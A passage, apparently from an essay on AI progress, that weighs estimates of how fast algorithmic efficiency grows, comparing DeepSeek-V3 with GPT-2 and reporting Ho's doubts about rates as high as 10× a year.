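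The first row is the main challenge to this argument. It uses the rate that would follow if Whitfill's correction applied in full to the 2024 study, and it more than doubles the time available compared with growth of 2× a year. But other methods give much higher estimates of progress, as does the comparison with GPT-2. Ho is more suspicious of the high estimates. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so growth of 10× a year would make its methods about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, although the two models' designs aren't very different. Better data and gains that grow with scale could account for some of that difference, but Ho isn't sure they explain enough of it.
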